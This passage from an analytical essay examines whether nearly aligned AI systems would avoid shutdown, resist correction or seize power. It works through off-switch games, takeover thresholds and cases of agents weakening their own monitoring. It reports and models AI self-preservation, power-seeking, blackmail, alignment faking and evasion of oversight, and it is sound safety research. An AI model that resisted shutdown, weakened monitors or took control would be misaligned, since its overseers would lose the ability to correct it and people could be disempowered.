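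Milli and colleagues also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first few orders and checks how often it would have chosen to follow an order of that kind if it had been the first it received. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. The test improved the results of robots with missing features, but Carey points out a kind of error it cannot catch. A robot that can't tell two actions apart will predict the person's orders perfectly but may still always carry out the wrong action. If one of the two actions is shutting down, the robot could pass the test and never shut down.

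*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small error in reading people can be enough to make a confident robot act without asking. In its example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always reliable. Once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. At 2%, Rob would be willing to ask only if it could ignore her answer.

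Neth's broader objection is that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. If people sometimes send misleading signals, whether the robot defers depends on its prior (its beliefs before it receives any evidence), and a correct prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to specify as a correct reward function. I think this is a sound objection to any guarantee that the robot will defer, but it is weaker when the prior is only slightly wrong, because the thresholds change gradually with the prior. Designers need a prior that leaves enough doubt about serious harms, which is less demanding than getting the prior exactly right.

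Even a robot with a correct model may not defer if it knows things that the person does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that robots helping perfectly rational people sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown, because a person with less information may stop a good action. Letting the two communicate a limited amount can even make the robot defer less. A person who watches a robot bypass the off switch cannot tell whether it has better information or a bad model.

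### Whether rough corrigibility corrects itself

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more optimistic about near misses. He argues that an agent that tries to satisfy people's short-term preferences will be corrigible, meaning it will let them correct it, if that is what they want. He expects a sufficiently corrigible agent to help its users find and fix its remaining faults, and so become more corrigible over time. Christiano compares this to a broad basin, because designers need only get close enough to corrigibility for the agent to keep improving.

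The 2e bound gives this some support. If the agent's goal is off by at most 0.1 in every state, the agent loses at most 0.2 per step, judged by its current goal, when it lets the designers replace that goal with the intended one. Shutdown could prevent it from achieving anything it hopes to achieve. An agent that nearly shares its designers' goal therefore has much less reason to resist correction than to resist shutdown.

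A patient agent might still resist shutdown, because even a small loss per step can add up to more than the one-time loss from resisting. The bound also does not cover goals that match the intended one only in training.

A simple model shows what the basin claim requires. Let x measure how far an agent is from full corrigibility, and suppose it resists correction when x exceeds 0.1. Each round of correction halves x, and further learning then adds 0.02. An agent that starts at 0.08 goes to 0.06, then 0.05, and settles near 0.04. One that starts at 0.12 resists, and nobody can fix it. With utility indifference, if tampering carries no penalty, the threshold is zero, so there is no basin. In the off-switch game, the threshold is above zero as long as the robot has some doubt about the human's preferences.

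Critics of Christiano's claim mostly doubt the other two numbers. Developers correct the behaviour they can see, but much of corrigibility lies in the agent's motives, which are hard to measure. If correction misses the fault entirely, an agent that starts at 0.04 reaches 0.1 after three rounds. Other critics doubt that training on people's immediate preferences would produce corrigibility.

An agent's values could also change suddenly. An agent that thinks about its own values might decide to keep helping its supervisor unless the supervisor tries to hurt someone it cares about. It may regard this exception as harmless and probably never relevant, and its everyday behaviour would stay the same. But it would now have a reason to overrule the supervisor, and its developers would see nothing to correct until the exception applied.

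## What follows for nearly aligned AI systems

If correction fails and a capable AI system keeps a slightly wrong goal, it may try to take power from people, depending on what the goal is. Researchers disagree about how wrong the goal has to be for this to happen. Thorstad thinks ordinary small errors would do little harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think even a nearly correct goal would probably lead to catastrophe. They argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone if developers built it with current methods.

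### Pursuing power and pursuing too much of it

Thorstad points out that power can be useful to an agent that does not pursue it, and that an agent can pursue power without going to extremes. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Fears of an AI takeover depend on the much stronger claim that agents will pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeed.

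This point applies more strongly to near-miss goals than to random ones, because an agent that shares almost all of its designers' values gives up much of what it cares about by robbing a bank, while an agent that wants only to make paperclips gives up nothing.

Thorstad therefore treats misalignment as a matter of degree. Slightly overvaluing green tea is not enough to make an AI cause a catastrophe. The AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or have some other goal that quickly outweighs that harm.

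Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors this large in systems that understand morality. One of his examples, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this. It refused, and mentioned saving lives and preventing suffering. Like its answer about keys and chests, the refusal shows what the model understands but not what it would do. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, models' actions did not match what they understood.

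### Whether value is fragile

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* describes a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind would find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind values the feelings that people enjoy but not the events behind them, so it feels that it has helped a friend without helping anyone. Yudkowsky argues that human values have more than one component whose loss alone would make the future worthless, but he does not claim this of every component.

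Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that these examples set one component of value to zero, so they are weak evidence about smaller errors. A face without a nose does not look like a typical human face, but image models that learn from many photographs almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Grace suspects that omitting boredom is similarly a mistake someone would make when writing down human values from memory, and that a system trained on a lot of data would make other, smaller mistakes. She also says she does not know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic.

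In the budget of 100 attributes, omitting an essential attribute could do unlimited harm, while underweighting it tenfold did little harm, which supports Grace's distinction. But a proxy that included every attribute and ignored only diminishing returns lost 90% of the total, which is a counterexample.

The comparison with faces is also weak because an image model draws typical faces, whereas a planner looks for the option with the highest score. A closer analogy would be searching all possible images for the one that a face detector rates highest, which may not look like a face at all. A system can therefore learn human values about as well as image models learn faces and still choose badly when it searches a very large set of options.

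Grace also argues that human values cover a region, since people would probably still differ somewhat after long reflection. If an AI system's values fall inside that region, its control of the future should be no worse in expectation than control by some other person. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the counterexample of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. The two groups share many habits of thought, but with enough power the classical utilitarians would fill the world with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it.

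The example makes Grace's conclusion less reassuring but does not weaken her reasoning. If two similar people would steer the future to opposite extremes, then anyone with unlimited power is dangerous, and Grace says we should then worry about problems more general than AI. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answer her point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argue that existing work already addresses her objections or that a slightly different version of the x-risk argument avoids them, and that current alignment techniques are probably insufficient.

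Grace concludes that the question is quantitative, and that nobody knows how close is close enough.

### An agent with a residual goal

We can make the question concrete with a system that gives a weight of w to a residual goal its designers never intended, such as making as much of some product as possible, and a weight of 1 − w to human values. While people are in charge, human values score 1 and the residual goal scores 0.01, because people let the system spend very little on it. If the system takes over, the residual goal scores 1 and human values score h. Takeover is better by the system's own goal when

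w + (1 − w) × h > 0.01 × w + (1 − w)

which rearranges to

w > (1 − h) / (1.99 − h)

Here h measures how good a world without human control is according to the system's version of human values. If the system thinks such a world is worthless, h is 0, and it prefers takeover only when w is above about 50%. That system would not count as nearly aligned. If a system thinks people lose very little by losing control, h might be 0.99, and it prefers takeover when w is above 1%.

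The residual goal may also do better than 0.01 under human control. The table gives the weight above which takeover pays.

| Value of a takeover to the system's version of human values (h) | Residual goal scores 0.01 without takeover | 0.5 without takeover | 0.9 without takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| −99 | 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 17% | 50% |
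| 0.99 | 1% | 2% | 9% |

Thorstad's two kinds of serious misalignment, rapid swamping and catastrophic underweighting, correspond to a high w and a high h respectively. The table also shows that they compound each other, so a system that undervalues human control can lead to disaster even when its residual weight looks negligible.

This does not contradict the 2e rule. If a takeover is worth 0 and the system values it at 0.99, its goal has an error of 0.99 in that one state, almost as large as the margin of 1. No goal that is within 0.5 of the right value everywhere would make the takeover the best option. Designers could easily miss such an error, though. While people are in charge, their health and comfort go together with their control over their own affairs, so a system can learn that people want health and comfort without learning that they also want control. Its behaviour in training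 would look the same either way.

The weight w isn't a fixed property of the goal either, because it depends on how much the system can achieve. Suppose a system values each extra cup of green tea at 0.001 and the disempowerment of humanity at −100. As an office assistant, it could arrange perhaps 500 extra cups, worth 0.5 in total. If it could take over enough farmland to produce a million cups, they would be worth 1,000, ten times the loss from disempowering humanity. The liking for tea, a trivial fault in the office, would then be a case of rapid swamping. It would stay trivial if the value of each further cup fell quickly enough.

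### When the system's human values are themselves incomplete

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the assumption that the rest of the system's goal is human values. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they write that giving a machine some humanlike values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. A system with a few humanlike drives might behave very well in training, yet the future it ranks highest might contain no flourishing people.

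In the example, h can therefore be greater than 1. The system then thinks the world after a takeover would be better, by its own version of human values, than the world people run. At h = 1.2 the threshold for w is below zero, so the system would take over even with no residual goal. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom is a case of this, since it would count an endlessly repeated perfect day as a great improvement on ordinary life.

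Yudkowsky and Soares offer the system with every human value except the love of novelty only as an illustration. They predict that current methods will miss human values by much more, and they argue that engineers who could get that close would almost surely also be able to stop the system from acting before they had finished. Their dispute with Thorstad and Grace is therefore largely about how big the errors will be, and only partly about what a small error would do.

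A less exotic omission can also push h above 1, because people do not run the world very well. Suppose that human values consist of welfare and self-government. People currently achieve a welfare of 0.6 and a self-government of 1. The system could raise welfare to 0.9, but only by taking control, which reduces self-government to 0. If it gives self-government a weight of g, it prefers to take over when

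0.9 × (1 − g) > 0.6 × (1 − g) + g

or when g is below about 23%. At a weight of 30% the system leaves people in charge, and at 20% it takes over. If the designers intended 30%, an error of ten percentage points in one weight is enough.

The threshold also rises with ability. A weaker system that could raise welfare only from 0.6 to 0.65 would take over only if g were below about 5%. A system with g at 10% would therefore respect human control while it was weak and stop doing so as it improved, with no change in its goal. But if welfare cannot exceed 1, a system with g above 29% will never prefer to take over, however able it becomes. Designers who want a margin that survives increases in ability should therefore have the system give substantial weight to human control in its own right, and should not rely on people happening to govern well.

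Some people hope for much less: that a misaligned system would care about people slightly and leave them a small share of the universe. Whether it would do so depends on how the value it places on resources grows with their amount. If the system gives people a weight of one millionth and the value of resources to each of its goals grows with their logarithm, it will spend one millionth of them on people. If value rises in proportion to resources, it will spend nothing on people, because each unit adds more value when spent on its other goals.

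Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a system that devotes some resources to people may not use those resources well. It might alter people to suit its other preferences, or hold them forever to the values of the 2020s. These outcomes are possible, but Yudkowsky and Soares offer them as illustrations in the supplement and give no way to estimate their likelihood.

### MacAskill's middle position

The philosopher William MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 and rejected its certainty. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Bensinger, 2025), MacAskill called the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", giving 1% to 40% as an example range. He put his own estimate at 1% to 10%. He expects people to first align systems slightly less capable than humans, then use those systems to help align the next ones.

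Bensinger, who defends the book, agrees that alignment need not be perfect. But he argues that a weak system that behaves well enough to keep its users is not aligned in the sense a superintelligence would have to be. He also thinks slower progress would help no more than ten extra years would have helped alchemists make gold. MacAskill replied that if present work is merely insufficient, those who are confident it will remain so, even with more time and help from AI systems, have to explain why.

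The residual-goal example partly supports both MacAskill and Bensinger. MacAskill is right that confidence in disaster is hard to justify, since the outcome depends on quantities such as h and g that nobody has measured. Bensinger is right that a chatbot's good behaviour is weak evidence about these quantities, because a chatbot that cannot take over never has to choose between human control and anything else.

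Part of their dispute is about how far training misses its target. The book compares AI training with natural selection, which favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that natural selection could not have made people want reproductive fitness directly, because people had no concept of it until recently. AI systems plausibly acquire concepts such as helpfulness and honesty much earlier, which makes these concepts more likely to shape what they want. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms disagrees with MacAskill's overall conclusion but accepts that the comparison with evolution has limited value.

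MacAskill also mentions making deals with misaligned systems, and according to Bensinger he suggested that even a superintelligent paperclip maker might be harmless if it disliked risk and kept its promises. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of seizing all the world's resources and gets nothing if it fails. If its satisfaction is the square root of its share, the attempt gives it an expected satisfaction of 0.3, while a guaranteed tenth of the resources gives it about 0.32, so it accepts the tenth. If its satisfaction is proportional to its share, the tenth gives it only 0.1, so it makes the attempt. A stronger system would also demand a larger share. With a 90% chance of success, even the system that dislikes risk would demand 81% of the resources.

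MacAskill can reject the book's certainty without holding that value is robust. His essay series *Better Futures* (2025) has a section called "Eutopia is fragile", and in the comment he says he expects the future to go badly even if alignment succeeds. A future can fall far short of the best one without any takeover, so someone can believe both that the best outcome is a narrow target and that most near misses would leave people in control.

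### Agents within reach of near-absolute power

In most of these calculations the takeover is certain to succeed. Tarsney explains why predictions about power-seeking depend so much on the chance of success. He describes an agent's position by the set of probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. One position gives more power than another if its set includes all of the other's distributions and at least one more.

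Real choices can rarely be ranked so clearly. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither position has more power in a sense that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose.

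Tarsney proves that this problem is general. If we know almost nothing about agents' goals, no ranking that covers every possible pair of positions can predict their choices. So in a world where many powerful parties hold each other in check, knowing that power is useful may give us little help in predicting what AI systems will do.

An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position can be better for it, whatever outcome it likes best. Near-absolute power is almost as good, because expected utility changes smoothly as the agent's options change. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless their prospects are already very good without it or seeking power has very large downsides.

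A nearly aligned system may fall under both exceptions. If it shares most of people's values, a world run by people is already fairly good by its standards, and a struggle for control would damage things it cares about. For the system with a residual weight of 2% and h = 0.99, a takeover that is sure to succeed is worth 0.01 more than leaving people in charge. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the residual goal with nothing and lowers the score for human values by some amount.

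| Damage that a failed attempt does to human values | Chance of success above which the system tries |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% |

A slightly misaligned system that thinks failure would harm nobody will try to gain power even when it is very unlikely to succeed, because it has almost nothing to lose. One that expects failure to do moderate harm will wait until success is nearly certain. The harm from a failed attempt therefore restrains such a system more than the small size of its misalignment does, and this restraint disappears as its chance of success approaches 100%.

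Grace says that even particularly evil people do nothing too objectionable most of the time, because it isn't in their interests. She thinks incentives could also keep AI systems with a range of imperfect values in line, though the range is probably smaller for more capable systems. In the table, incentives work by lowering the odds of success or raising the damage from failure, and neither can help once the system is certain to succeed.

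Tarsney's result does not show that near-absolute power would be harmful in the hands of a nearly aligned agent, and he says he has not argued that real agents' goals are anything like random. He also notes that power need not come at anyone's expense. If friends ordering a pizza all like mushrooms and green peppers, and each would give way to any other who asked for something else, then each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises where people want different things and will not defer. A nearly aligned system's goals differ only slightly from the intended ones, but to avoid conflict it would also have to be willing to defer on those differences.

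His framework leaves out preferences about one's own actions, such as a dislike of seizing power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for power, so the two cancel out. That reasoning does not carry over to goals close to the intended ones, because designers would deliberately try to instil the dislike. Thorstad observes that most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing, regardless of their chances of doing it. A system that had learned this attitude would need a larger gain before it tried to seize power, and the stronger the attitude, the larger the gain would have to be.

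### Evidence from current models

Researchers have begun to test whether training makes language models more inclined towards the strategies that instrumental convergence predicts. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one model through its later training, OLMo-3-7B-Think, which has public snapshots from different stages of training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding and rewards the correct ones.

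They gave 16 snapshots the same 76 tasks from a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. The tasks test whether a model evades shutdown, hacks computer systems, copies itself, hides unwanted behaviour, pretends to be aligned or deceives people. In one task, the model has to help organise a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt and describe its planned actions, including any that people might not notice straight away. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour.

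| Stage of training | Share of answers that counted as instrumental |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of RLVR | 46.1% |
| Step 800 of RLVR | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose at first, then fell to less than half its starting value. Compared with the model at the first stage in the table, the final model switched to a non-instrumental answer on 13 tasks and to an instrumental one on 3. Alparslan and colleagues also compared the beginning and end of this process in a version of the model with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and found that the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. The larger model was more instrumental than the smaller one at both points, which fits the worry that capability brings such behaviour, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

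The smaller model's average score fell by only about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224, while the share above the cut-off halved. The peak is also uncertain. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's answers but only 55% of those from step 200. Chance agreement would be 50% if each judge split its verdicts evenly. The wording of the prompts does not seem to explain the pattern, since adjusting for a simple measure of how harmful each prompt sounded left the averages unchanged.

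Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics and code give a model little direct reason to gather resources or deceive people. This is plausible, and it fits the view that power-seeking depends on what an objective rewards. They also warn that training may have made the model less likely to express reasoning about such behavior without removing that reasoning, and they caution against taking the result as evidence that models trained this way are safe.

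The experiment provides little evidence about goals close to the intended one. The goals came from the prompts, so the researchers could not compare an intended reward with a slightly different learned one. They also scored what the model wrote about a scenario, not what it would give up to gain power. Alarming text, or the lack of it, is not a reliable measure of a model's margin against taking power. The model also had no real chance of taking over, and when the odds of success are low, a slightly misaligned system behaves much like an aligned one.

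In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them. These actions are closer to the behaviour at issue than benchmark answers are. They show that agents can weaken oversight without anyone intending it, but not how far the agents' goals were from the intended ones. An agent might do the same because it misread its instructions despite having exactly the intended goal, because it valued finishing its task slightly too much, or because it wanted to escape oversight for its own sake.

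Researchers could distinguish these explanations better by repeatedly giving an agent the chance to switch off its monitor, varying how much of its task it must sacrifice to do so, and recording the point at which it stops. An agent that had misread its instructions should leave the monitor alone once the instructions were clear. One with a slight bias towards finishing the task should leave it alone once switching it off slowed the work down, and one that wanted to escape oversight would keep switching it off even as the sacrifice grew. The sacrifice at which the agent stopped would be a direct estimate of its margin, at least for stakes as small as those in the test.
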